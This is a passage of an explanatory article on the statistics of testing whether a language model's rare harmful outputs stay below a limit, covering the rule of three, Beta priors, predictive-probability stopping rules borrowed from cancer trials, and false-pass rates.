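# Testing whether a new AI model's rare harmful outputs stay below a limit: predictive stopping rules and data borrowed from earlier versions

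## What does it take to show that harmful outputs are rarer than a limit?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that refuses a dangerous request ninety-nine times may comply on the hundredth. Developers therefore test a new model many times before they release it. A finite test can't show that harmful outputs never occur, but it can show that they occur less often than some limit, such as one run in a thousand.

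Such tests are expensive, because each run uses computing time and someone has to decide whether the output was harmful. Statisticians who design clinical trials face the same problem with rare side effects, and two of their Bayesian tools also work for testing AI models. One is a rule for ending a test early, once the final result is nearly certain. The other counts results from an earlier version of the model as evidence about the new one. Both build on a simpler calculation of how many runs a developer needs without either tool.

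A small rate of harmful outputs matters when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce about one a day. If the chance is one in a thousand, it will produce about a thousand a day.

### What a harm rate measures

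A run is one prompt given to the model, the model's output, and a judge's verdict of harmful or not harmful. The judge may be a person or a model. A clean run is one judged not harmful. The harm rate, written p, is the probability that a run is harmful when its prompt is drawn from a stated distribution of test prompts. The limit is the harm rate that the new model must stay below.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use nearly the same setup, but give each prompt its own probability of producing a harmful output. The harm rate is the average of these probabilities over the test distribution. A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean, for example, that every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing harm, or that one prompt in 1,000 always does and the rest never do. As long as each run draws a fresh prompt at random, the number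 of harmful outputs follows the same distribution in both cases, and the calculations below hold. They need correction if a tester reuses prompts, because the runs are then correlated.

The rate of harmful outputs that a test estimates depends on the test setup as well as the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists the system prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the decoding method, the distribution of prompts, and the judge. A tester can therefore change the rate without changing the model, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also points out. The judge alone can change it a lot. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests. A keyword check found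 at least one successful answer for every request, while a language model acting as judge found one for only half of them.

A claim that a model's harmful outputs stay below 1 in 1,000 therefore means little until the developer specifies the prompts, the settings and the judge. Kher and colleagues add that if the judge is a model that can give different verdicts on the same output, the rate describes the whole pipeline, including the judge.

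### Counting clean runs

If each run independently produces a harmful output with probability p, the probability that n runs produce none is (1 − p)^n.

Now take a model whose harm rate stands exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, so that it ought to fail. A hundred runs of this model will all be clean with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. A thousand will all be clean 37% of the time. To bring the probability down to 5%, the developer has to solve

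(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 clean runs. If the developer passes a model only when all 2,995 runs are clean, a model at the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, and a worse model has an even smaller chance.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Equivalently, n clean runs rule out harm rates above about 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought the rule to the attention of surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero complications for the new keyhole operations. The paper applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major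 blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

The table gives the exact number of clean runs for a range of limits.

| Limit | Rule of three | Clean runs needed, 5% error | Clean runs needed, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
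| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Cutting the limit tenfold multiplies the number of samples needed by ten, while cutting the allowed error probability fivefold increases it by only about half. For harm rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible.

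The 3/n bound is a worst case, so it is higher than the best estimate of the risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson illustrate this in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* with a hospital that has had no incidents in 100 patients. The rule gives a risk of up to 3%, but the likely risk is much closer to zero. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which is about 1 in 7,500 for 2,995 clean runs. A clean series gives no useful lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact confidence interval for proportions, to harmful outputs, and the lower end of that interval is zero when the tester has seen none.

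A more practical weakness of the zero-harm test is that a single harmful output fails even a good model. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, will produce at least one harmful output in 2,995 runs about 26% of the time. Its developer would want a test that the model can still pass after one harmful output.

### From a count to a probability

Bayesian statistics offers a convenient way to build one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines the terms in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A prior distribution expresses what people know about an unknown quantity, here the harm rate, before the study. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior distribution, which expresses what they know afterwards.

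The Beta distribution is the usual prior for a probability because it is easy to update. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). If a test of n runs produces k harmful outputs, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The tester simply adds the number of harmful outputs to *a* and the number of clean runs to *b*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, likewise treat a Beta(a, b) prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* harmful outputs in *a* + *b* runs.

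The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After n clean runs it becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the posterior probability that the harm rate lies below a limit L is

1 − (1 − L)^(n+1).

This is the zero-harm calculation with n + 1 in place of n. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the posterior probability reaches 95% after 2,994 clean runs, one fewer than before.

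The flat prior is an odd description of anyone's beliefs about a modern language model. It puts half of its probability on harm rates above 50%, and only one part in a thousand on rates below 1 in 1,000. Winkler and colleagues object to it on these grounds. They also show that supposedly uninformative priors give very different results when no harmful event has occurred. Changing only the prior to Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, would let the developer stop after about 1,920 clean runs instead of 2,994. Priors still more concentrated near 0 and 1 would require even fewer.

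Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should put their real knowledge into the prior. A developer with results from an earlier version has such knowledge, though turning it into a prior takes some care. Until the developer has done that, a strong argument for the flat prior is that it is the most demanding of the three.

### The standard test

The examples below all use the same standard test. The limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer makes at most 5,000 runs, and the prior on the harm rate is flat. The model passes if the posterior probability that its harm rate is below the limit is at least 95%.

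After 5,000 runs with k harmful outputs, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 5,001 − k). The middle column of the next table gives the posterior probability that the model's rate of harmful outputs is below 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the probability that a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce k or fewer harmful outputs in 5,000 runs.

| Harmful outputs in 5,000 runs | Posterior probability of being below the limit | Chance of so few from a model at the limit |
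|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 87.6% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 26.5% |

So the Bayesian rule amounts to counting harmful outputs. A model passes with at most one in 5,000 runs and fails with two or more.

A test of 5,000 runs is long enough to allow one harmful output, but not two. With one harmful output, the posterior probability that the harm rate is below the limit first reaches 95% at 4,741 runs. With two, it takes about 6,300. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 91% chance of passing the 5,000-run test, compared with 74% for the 2,995-run test that allows no harmful outputs.

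Models closer to the limit still often fail the test. One with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, passes only 29% of the time. This is a problem for the developer, because such a model meets the developer's own standard. Only more runs or other evidence will make these failures less common.

### A 95% probability is not a 5% error rate

The two right-hand columns of the table add up to almost exactly 100% in every row because the prior is flat. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the harm rate is at or above the limit equals the chance that a model at the limit would produce k or fewer harmful outputs in n + 1 runs, and one extra run in 5,000 barely changes that chance. The two probabilities measure different things, although they are close enough here to be easily confused. With any other prior, they can differ by more.

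The error rate is the probability that a model at the limit passes the test. It is 4.0% for the standard test, and a model at twice the limit would pass about 0.05% of the time. The error rate is a property of the test, so the developer can compute it before the first run and without a prior. The posterior probability is the probability that this particular model is below the limit, given the results and the prior.

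Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, work through the consequences for drug trials. Alongside the error rate they define the probability of an incorrect decision, meaning the share of declared successes in which the treatment is in fact ineffective. This share depends on how many ineffective treatments enter the trials in the first place. In the terms of the standard test it is

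The share of passing models that are bad is (error rate × share of bad models) / (error rate × share of bad models + pass rate of good models × share of good models), where the error rate is the chance that a bad model passes.

Some of a developer's candidate models might have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and the rest, the bad ones, a rate exactly at the limit. If the two kinds are equally common, about 4% of the models that pass the test will be bad. If nine in ten candidates are bad, about 29% of those that pass will be bad, even though the test and its error rate of 4.0% are the same.

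A careful report would give both the error rate and the share of passes that are wrong. A regulator will usually want the error rate, because it doesn't depend on what the developer believes. According to Yang and colleagues, most confirmatory Bayesian trials still choose their threshold to control it. The share of wrong passes is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on a model that has passed, but it is only as reliable as the assumption about where the models come from.

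### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur approaches the problem from the side of the reader of a test report. How much should a clean result change the mind of somebody who was unsure? She compares two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate, or it has an acceptable one, which in her main examples is half as high. A clean result multiplies the odds of the first against the second by the likelihood ratio

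[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. A fixed set of prompts reaches its ceiling for evidence of safety when no run produces a harmful output.

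Her central example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests. If none of them produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio for an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 against an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000 is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would lower their probability that the model has the elevated rate only from 50% to about 43%. A single harmful output among the 520 would be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54.

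More common harms are much easier to test for. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold toward the safer hypothesis, and AdvBench is larger than that. Kaur stresses this point against critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. At 1 in 1,000, the same shift takes 4,602 clean runs, and the largest of the eight public test suites she reviewed has 2,100 items. The standard test is long enough, because by her formula 5,000 clean runs shift the odds by a factor of 12. Even with one harmful output, the result favours the safer hypothesis by about six to one, which is consistent with a rule that lets such a model pass.

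Kaur derives the required shift from the starting odds and from how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator that starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 9,204 clean runs for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

For sufficiently rare harms, the required number of runs exceeds any realistic budget. If a developer can do at most 100,000 runs and wants a clean result to shift the odds by at least a factor of two, Kaur's formula shows that this is possible only for harm rates of about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. For rarer harms, no fixed set of prompts within that budget can shift the odds that much, however well chosen the prompts are. She recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such harms instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

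The boundary's existence matters more than its exact position. A factor of two is a weak standard, and requiring a factor of ten would raise the boundary to 4.6 in 100,000. Keeping the factor of two but comparing the elevated rate with one a tenth as high, instead of half as high, would lower it to about 0.8 in 100,000. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs and published the analysis as a preprint, does not claim that the mathematics is new and traces it to the literature behind the rule of three. In her review of existing suites, she took the harm rates from the few published estimates instead of measuring them.

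Kaur's result also assumes that the runs are approximately independent draws at one constant rate and that the judge applies one fixed rule throughout, since a stricter judge would flag more outputs and raise the rate. Her boundary for benchmarks applies to prompts that the tester fixes in advance. Skilled attackers who adapt to the model's answers can do far better, provided that they succeed often against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones. With invented success rates of 90% and 10%, for example, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean benchmark runs at 1 in 1,000. For Kaur, the most important open question about her result is whether the effort required for adaptive testing grows more slowly than 1/p as harms become rarer. She says a demonstration that it does would overturn her boundary.

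## How does a predictive-probability rule decide whether to go on testing?

The standard test allows up to 5,000 runs, but its result is often clear before the end. A model that produces two harmful outputs in the first 300 runs has already failed, and one that produces none in the first 4,500 will almost certainly pass. A developer who checks the results along the way can stop early in both cases.

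To decide consistently whether to go on testing, the developer can use the predictive probability, which is the probability, given the runs so far, that the test will end in a pass if it continues to its maximum length. If this probability falls below a lower cutoff, the developer stops and the model fails (a futility stop). If it rises above an upper cutoff, the developer stops and the model passes (a success stop). Otherwise testing continues.

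### Origins in cancer trials

The rule comes from phase II cancer trials, in which researchers give a new treatment to a few dozen patients to decide whether to test it in a large trial. Each patient either responds to the treatment or doesn't, just as each run of a model is either harmful or clean. In *A predictive probability design for phase II cancer clinical trials*, Lee and Liu (2008) credit Herson with first designing such trials around predictive probability, in 1979. They criticise his version because he took the maximum number of patients and the pass mark from a conventional design and chose his cutoffs somewhat arbitrarily, which left the trial's error rates without any guarantee.

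Lee and Liu compare their design with a common two-stage design by Simon. In one example, the standard treatment for lung cancer works in 20% of patients and researchers hope a new one will work in 40%. Simon's design has a single interim look, after 19 patients, and stops the trial if three or fewer have responded. Lee and Liu object that hospitals recruiting patients in parallel find it hard to pause at exactly the planned number. The design also has no formal way to stop before the planned look, however many treatments fail in a row.

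Researchers can use the predictive probability to check the results after any patient. Lee and Liu search over the maximum number of patients, the lower cutoff and the threshold for the final verdict, and choose the smallest trial that keeps both error rates within set limits. In the lung cancer example, their design and Simon's both need at most 36 patients. If the new treatment is no better than the old one, their design stops early 86% of the time and Simon's 46%. The average number of patients is nearly the same, 27.7 for their design and 28.3 for Simon's, because many of the additional stops come close to the end of the trial.

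### The calculation step by step

Applied to the standard test, the method has five steps.

1. Update the posterior. After n runs with k harmful outputs, the flat prior has become Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).
2. Find the probability of each possible number of harmful outputs in the m = 5,000 − n runs that remain. If the developer knew the harm rate, this number would follow a binomial distribution. Averaging the binomial over the posterior gives the beta-binomial distribution, which is more spread out because the harm rate is uncertain. The probability of j further harmful outputs is C(m, j) × B(1 + k + j, 1 + n − k + m − j) / B(1 + k, 1 + n − k), where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of m and B is the beta function.
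3. For each j, check whether a full test with k + j harmful outputs would end in a pass.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the values of j that would. The sum is the predictive probability.
5. Compare the sum with the lower and upper cutoffs.

Lee and Liu illustrate the calculation with a trial of at most 40 patients, in which 16 of the first 23 have responded. The treatment succeeds if, at the end, the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds 60% is above 90%. That takes 28 responses in 40 patients, so at least 12 of the remaining 17 must respond. Under the beta-binomial distribution, the probability of this is 57%, so the trial continues if the lower cutoff is 10%.

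The calculation needs two kinds of threshold, which are easy to confuse. A finished test passes if it meets the threshold on the posterior probability, which is 95% in the standard test. The thresholds on the predictive probability determine only whether to finish the test. Kaizer, Zabor and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility*, point out that designers have to tune both kinds together because each affects the error rates. Their free software package, ppseq, does this for clinical trials.

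### The standard test

A model passes the standard test with at most one harmful output in 5,000 runs, so step 4 has at most two terms to add. If the first n runs are all clean, the model can pass with no further harmful output, which has probability (n + 1)/5,001, or with exactly one, which has probability (n + 1)(5,000 − n)/(5,000 × 5,001). The sum is

(n + 1)(10,000 − n) / (5,000 × 5,001).

If one of the n runs was harmful, all the remaining runs must be clean. The predictive probability is then

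n(n + 1) / (5,000 × 5,001).

With two or more harmful outputs it is zero.

| Runs so far | No harmful output | One harmful output | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 4% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 64% | 16% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 84% | 36% | 0 |
| 4,000 | 96% | 64% | 0 |
| 4,500 | 99% | 81% | 0 |

After 2,000 runs, one harmful output therefore lowers the chance of passing from 64% to 16%. The limit of 1 in 1,000 affects these chances only by determining the pass mark, which is the maximum number of harmful outputs a finished test can have and still pass. The limit doesn't appear in either formula.

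Suppose the developer sets the cutoffs at 5% and 95%. If the first harmful output comes at or before run 1,117, the predictive probability is below 5% and the test stops for futility. If it comes later, testing continues until a second harmful output appears or until run 4,874, when the predictive probability with one harmful output first exceeds 95%. A test with no harmful outputs ends in a pass after 3,882 runs, which saves the last 1,118.

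The numbers 1,117 and 3,882 add up to almost exactly 5,000 because of how the predictive probability depends on t, the fraction of the test that is complete. The probability is close to t² with one harmful output and to 1 − (1 − t)² with none. The first reaches 5% when 22% of the test is complete, and the second reaches 95% when 22% remains.

The developer can write these boundaries down before the first run and doesn't need to do any statistical calculations during the test. Sambucini (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials*, notes the same practical advantage for clinical trials. The developer also doesn't have to check the results after every run. If the judge delivers verdicts in batches of 500, a total of one harmful output stops the test at 500 or 1,000 runs but not at 1,500, and a test with no harmful outputs passes at 4,000.

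Checking the data less often mainly delays stopping. In Lee and Liu's lung cancer example, the chance of accepting an ineffective treatment was 8.8% whether they checked after every patient, every fifth or every tenth. But the share of trials of an ineffective treatment that stopped early fell from 86% with checks after every patient to 45% with checks after every tenth.

### Choosing the cutoffs

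Se Yoon Lee's 2024 tutorial for trial sponsors, *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, puts the usual lower cutoff between 1% and 20%. A higher cutoff ends more hopeless tests early, but also more tests that would have succeeded. The choice of cutoff within this range affects the standard test considerably.

| Lower cutoff | One harmful output stops the test if it comes by run |
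|---|---|
| 1% | 499 |
| 5% | 1,117 |
| 10% | 1,580 |
| 20% | 2,235 |

The upper cutoff has a similar effect on clean tests. They end in a pass after 3,419 runs with a cutoff of 90%, 3,882 with 95%, and 4,500 with 99%.

Lee and Liu rule out success stops by setting the upper cutoff to 100%, because patients in a trial benefit from a treatment that works and a full trial measures its response rate more precisely. A model test has no patients who would benefit from more runs, so a developer has more reason than a cancer researcher to use a success stop. Finishing the test still makes sense for a developer who wants a precise estimate of the harm rate as well as a verdict.

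*Simulation‐Based Bayesian Predictive Probability of Success for Interim Monitoring of Clinical Trials* describes trials that stop enrolling patients once those already enrolled will probably be enough for success. The researchers follow those patients to the end before analysing the result. A developer who relies on slow human judges could similarly stop generating outputs once those awaiting a verdict will probably be enough for a pass, and declare the pass only after the judges have finished. The prediction would then have to cover the outputs awaiting a verdict instead of all the runs up to 5,000.

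### Why a clean test would stop at once

Under the flat prior, the predictive probability of a pass before the first run is only 0.04%, far below any sensible lower cutoff. A developer who applied the 5% cutoff from the start would therefore stop after the first run and fail every model, whether the run was clean or not.

The reason is that the flat prior makes every possible number of harmful outputs, from 0 to 5,000, equally probable, and only two of these 5,001 outcomes are passes. Clean runs raise the predictive probability, but it takes 126 of them to bring it above 5%. After 100 clean runs, the posterior mean harm rate is still about 1 in 100, so about 48 harmful outputs are expected in the remaining 4,900 runs.

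This problem hardly affects trials of common events. Lee and Liu's lung cancer trial succeeds with 11 or more responses in 36 patients, which covers 26 of the 37 possible outcomes. Under a flat prior, the predictive probability would therefore start at 70%. The flat prior causes so much trouble in the standard test because only a small share of the possible outcomes count as a pass.

One remedy is to start looking later. Lee and Liu wait for results from ten patients, so that a few chance failures don't end the trial. Ten runs would be too few here, because the developer has to wait for at least 126 runs if the lower cutoff is 5%, and 527 if it is 20%. A first look at 1,000 runs leaves a comfortable margin, since the predictive probability of a clean test has reached 36% by then. The delay has little downside, because the developer can still stop at any time if a second harmful output appears.

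Starting later, or forbidding futility stops while every run is clean, prevents the absurd result but leaves the prediction too pessimistic. For example, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 that produces one harmful output in its first 1,000 runs has a 67% chance of getting through the remaining 4,000 without another. Under the flat prior, the predicted chance is 4%, so the developer stops the test.

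The more thorough remedy is to use a better prior for the prediction, which the developer can do without changing the prior for the final verdict. Se Yoon Lee stresses that sponsors can combine a Bayesian prediction at the interim look with any final test, Bayesian or not, because the prediction only decides whether to continue. To calculate how large a trial should be, he likewise uses one prior to generate plausible data and another to analyse them. In the standard test, the developer can therefore keep the pass mark at one harmful output in 5,000 and predict the remaining runs with more realistic assumptions.

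For example, a developer might use a Beta(1, 1,000) prior for the prediction. This prior has a mean of about 1 in 1,000 and is the same as the flat prior updated with 999 clean runs. The predictive probability then starts at 31%, and a clean test never comes near the lower cutoff. One harmful output stops the test only if it comes by run 342, compared with run 1,117 under the flat prior.

With the same prior, a clean test also stops for success earlier, at run 3,658 instead of run 3,882. A developer who wants to be lenient about futility but strict about success can use this prior for the lower cutoff and keep the flat prior for the upper one. Results from an earlier version of the model are an obvious source for a realistic prior, if they are relevant to the new version.

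The prior can change an interim decision even when events are common. In *Applications of the prediction of satisfaction design*, Djeridi, Ghouar and colleagues (2024) use an index that is related to the predictive probability but also gives more weight to more convincing successes. In their example, the standard treatment works in 30% of patients, the trial has 27 patients, and researchers check the results after the first ten. If three of the ten have responded, the index is 0.26 under a flat prior and 0.61 under a prior concentrated around a response rate of 50%. With their cutoff of 0.5, the trial stops under the flat prior and continues under the concentrated one. Both priors have a mean of 50%, so the difference comes entirely from how concentrated they are.

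### Other ways to decide when to stop

A developer could also base the decision on the current posterior or on the probability of a pass at one assumed harm rate (which statisticians call conditional power), or stop only once the result is certain. The next table uses cutoffs of 5% and 95% for every rule except the last. It leaves out futility stops in tests without a harmful output, which a developer using a flat prior has to rule out anyway. For conditional power, it assumes a harm rate at the limit for the decision to pass the model and a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the decision to fail it.

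| Basis for stopping | Clean test ends in a pass after | One harmful output stops the test if it comes by run | Second harmful output stops the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability, flat prior | 3,882 runs | 1,117 | always |
| Current posterior, flat prior | 2,994 runs | 354 | only by run 817 |
| Conditional power | 4,645 runs | never | always |
| Certainty | 4,999 runs | never | always |

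#### The current posterior

The simplest alternative is to stop as soon as the posterior probability of being below the limit reaches 95% or falls below 5%. The posterior probability measures how strong the evidence is now, regardless of how many runs remain, so it can differ widely from the predictive probability. After 2,000 runs of the standard test with no harmful output, the posterior probability is 86% and the predictive probability is 64%. With one harmful output they are 59% and 16%, and with two they are 32% and 0.

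A model with two harmful outputs can't pass the standard test, because it would need about 6,300 runs to pass and the test is shorter than that. If the developer continued, it would pay for 3,000 more runs that can't affect the verdict. The posterior alone would not justify stopping, because it still gives a 32% chance that the model is below the limit, and a long enough test might confirm that it is.

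A clean test reaches a posterior probability of 95% after 2,994 runs, almost 900 runs before the predictive rule stops. The predictive probability is then 84%, so under the flat prior there is still a 16% chance that a full test would end in a failure. Passing the model at that point also raises the risk of a false pass, because a bad model can pass with 2,994 clean runs or, failing that, with a single harmful output in 4,741. Se Yoon Lee warns that using the same posterior threshold at every look raises the overall error rate above its intended level, so the thresholds at interim looks must be stricter.

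In the standard test, the predictive rule is stricter in the sense that when a clean test stops at run 3,882, the posterior probability that the model's rate of harmful outputs is below the limit is already 97.9%. The rule can still pass some models that would have failed the full test, because it stops before the result is certain.

Clinical comparisons differ on which rule stops more trials of ineffective treatments early. In Lee and Liu's lung cancer example, their predictive rule stopped 86% of such trials early, while a posterior rule stopped only 45%. In Sambucini's comparison, where the standard treatment works in 40% of patients, both rules stopped about 90% early. The posterior rule stopped them sooner, after an average of 16 patients instead of 26, but it also gave up on more good treatments. When the new treatment worked in 60% of patients, 76% of trials succeeded under the posterior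 rule and 86% under the predictive rule.

The choice of posterior rule explains much of the disagreement. Lee and Liu stopped only when the probability that the treatment reached its ambitious target fell below 0.1%. Sambucini stopped much more readily, when the probability that it beat the standard treatment by ten percentage points fell to about 28%. She also tested a posterior rule whose cutoff starts low and rises as the trial proceeds, and with it she identified good treatments about as often as with the predictive rule. Much of the predictive rule's advantage therefore seems to come from making it harder to stop early in the trial, which designers can also do in other ways. A predictive rule does this with a fixed cutoff because the calculation accounts for how much of the trial remains.

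#### Conditional power

Conditional power avoids the prior altogether. The developer assumes a particular harm rate and calculates the probability that the test will end in a pass, given the results so far. With no harmful output after n runs, at most one of the remaining m runs may be harmful. The conditional power at harm rate p is then

(1 − p)^m + m × p × (1 − p)^(m−1).

With one harmful output, only the first term remains. The answer depends heavily on the assumption, as the figures after 2,000 runs show.

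| Assumed harm rate | No harmful output so far | One harmful output so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 74% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 56% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive probability, flat prior | 64% | 16% |

The harm rate is usually chosen to make each decision cautious. Lan, Simon and Halperin, in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, proposed ending a trial early based on conditional probabilities. They assume that the treatment doesn't work when deciding whether to declare success early, and that it does work when deciding whether to declare failure early. *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials* likewise suggests that a trial may reasonably end when success is quite unlikely even under optimistic assumptions.

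In the standard test, the developer passes a model early only if even a model at the limit would probably go on to pass. If no harmful output has appeared, this happens after 4,645 runs, when 355 remain. The developer fails a model early only if even a good model would probably go on to fail. After one harmful output, a good model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 always has at least a 60% chance of finishing the test without another, so the first harmful output never stops the test, even if it comes in the first run.

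The predictive probability is the average of the conditional power over all harm rates, weighted by the posterior. Some statisticians call this average predictive power, and Se Yoon Lee distinguishes it from predictive probability because predictive power mixes frequentist and Bayesian ideas. In the standard test the two are equal, because averaging over harm rates and then adding up the passing outcomes gives the same result as doing those steps in the reverse order.

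Conditional power and predictive probability differ in how they handle uncertainty about the harm rate. Conditional power is easier to defend to somebody who distrusts the prior, but it assumes the harm rate is known. Predictive probability averages over possible harm rates, so it is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for another thousand runs, as long as the prior is reasonable. The flat prior is a poor choice for this purpose, and because it is pessimistic, the conditional-power figures are a useful check.

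#### Stopping only when the result is certain

The most cautious rule is to stop only when the remaining runs can't change the verdict. A second harmful output makes a pass impossible, so the test ends there. A test with no harmful outputs is certain to pass only after 4,999 runs, because one harmful output in the last run would still be acceptable. This rule needs no prior or assumed harm rate.

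For bad models, it already achieves most of the possible saving in runs. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 produces its second harmful output after 200 runs on average. It saves almost no runs on a good model, because the developer has to complete nearly the whole test before passing the model. The predictive rule's main advantage is therefore its early stop for success, which saves more than 1,100 runs when the test produces no harmful outputs. In exchange, the developer accepts that the full test might have failed the model, with a probability of just under 5% if the prior is right.

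## How many runs do stopping rules save, and how often do they pass an unsafe model?

A rule that ends some tests early will pass some models that would have failed after the full 5,000 runs, and fail some that would have passed. When choosing a rule, a developer therefore has to weigh the runs it saves against how often it passes a model whose harm rate is at or above the limit (a false pass).

### False passes at the limit

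A bad model is most likely to pass when its rate of harmful outputs is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, so its chance of passing at that rate is the test's highest false-pass rate. This chance is easy to calculate for each rule because the standard test allows at most one harmful output. The table assumes predictive cutoffs of 5% and 95%, a check after every run, and no stopping for futility before the first harmful output.

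| Rule | Passes with no harmful output after | Passes with one harmful output after | False passes at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs | 4.0% |
| Predictive success stops | 3,882 runs | 4,874 runs | 5.0% |
| Predictive success and futility stops | 3,882 runs | 4,874 runs, if the harmful output came after run 1,117 | 4.2% |
| Posterior of 95%, checked after every run | 2,994 runs | 4,741 runs | 7.6% |

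With predictive success stops, a model at the limit passes if its first 3,882 runs are all clean, which has a probability of 0.999^3,882, or 2.06%. It also passes if it produces one harmful output in those runs and none in the next 992, which has a probability of 3,882 × 0.001 × 0.999^4,873, or 2.96%. The total is 5.02%, one percentage point more than for the fixed test, because some models that pass early would have produced another harmful output later.

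Futility stops, by contrast, reduce false passes to 4.2%, because they fail every model whose first harmful output comes by run 1,117, including some that would have gone on to pass. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) calls it a common misconception that checking only for futility raises the rate of false positives. Such checks reduce the chance of recognising a treatment that works.

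They also advise that stopping rules should generally not bind a trial's oversight board, which may have good reasons to continue. A developer who sometimes overrules a futility stop loses part of the reduction and should report the 5.0% figure instead.

Checking the posterior after every run is much riskier. A model at the limit has a 5.0% chance of passing after 2,994 clean runs, and another 2.6% chance of passing later with one harmful output. Its total chance of passing grows with the maximum length of the test, because a longer test allows more harmful outputs and gives the model more chances to pass. With a maximum of 10,000 runs, the total would be about 12%.

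Without a maximum number of runs, every model at the limit would eventually pass. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about p-values, which measure how surprising the results would be if a hypothesis were true. A tester who keeps checking the p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Under the flat prior, the posterior probability that a model is at or above the limit is almost identical to a p-value, so it behaves the same way.

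Clinical statisticians usually deal with repeated looks at the data by demanding stronger evidence at each one. Ciolino and colleagues describe three standard schemes for a trial with five looks and an overall error rate of 5%. Pocock's scheme requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires one below 0.001 at the first four looks and below the usual 0.05 at the fifth. The O'Brien-Fleming scheme starts very strict and relaxes to about 0.04 at the last look.

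A developer can apply the same idea directly to the standard test. To keep the false-pass rate at the limit below 5%, the developer can let a clean test pass after 3,677 runs and require all 5,000 from a test with one harmful output. Clean tests then end 205 runs sooner than under the predictive rule, with practically the same false-pass rate. Raising the upper predictive cutoff to 99% also brings the rate below 5%, to 4.2%, but a clean test then takes 4,500 runs. Because there are so few ways to pass, the predictive probability is mainly a convenient way to find stopping points, and the developer should calculate the false-pass rate for the points chosen.

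### Does it matter why the tester stopped?

Suppose one tester plans 2,994 runs, while another checks the results after every run and plans to stop once the posterior probability that the harmful-output rate is below the limit reaches 95%. Both finish with 2,994 clean runs. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the two testers have equally good evidence.

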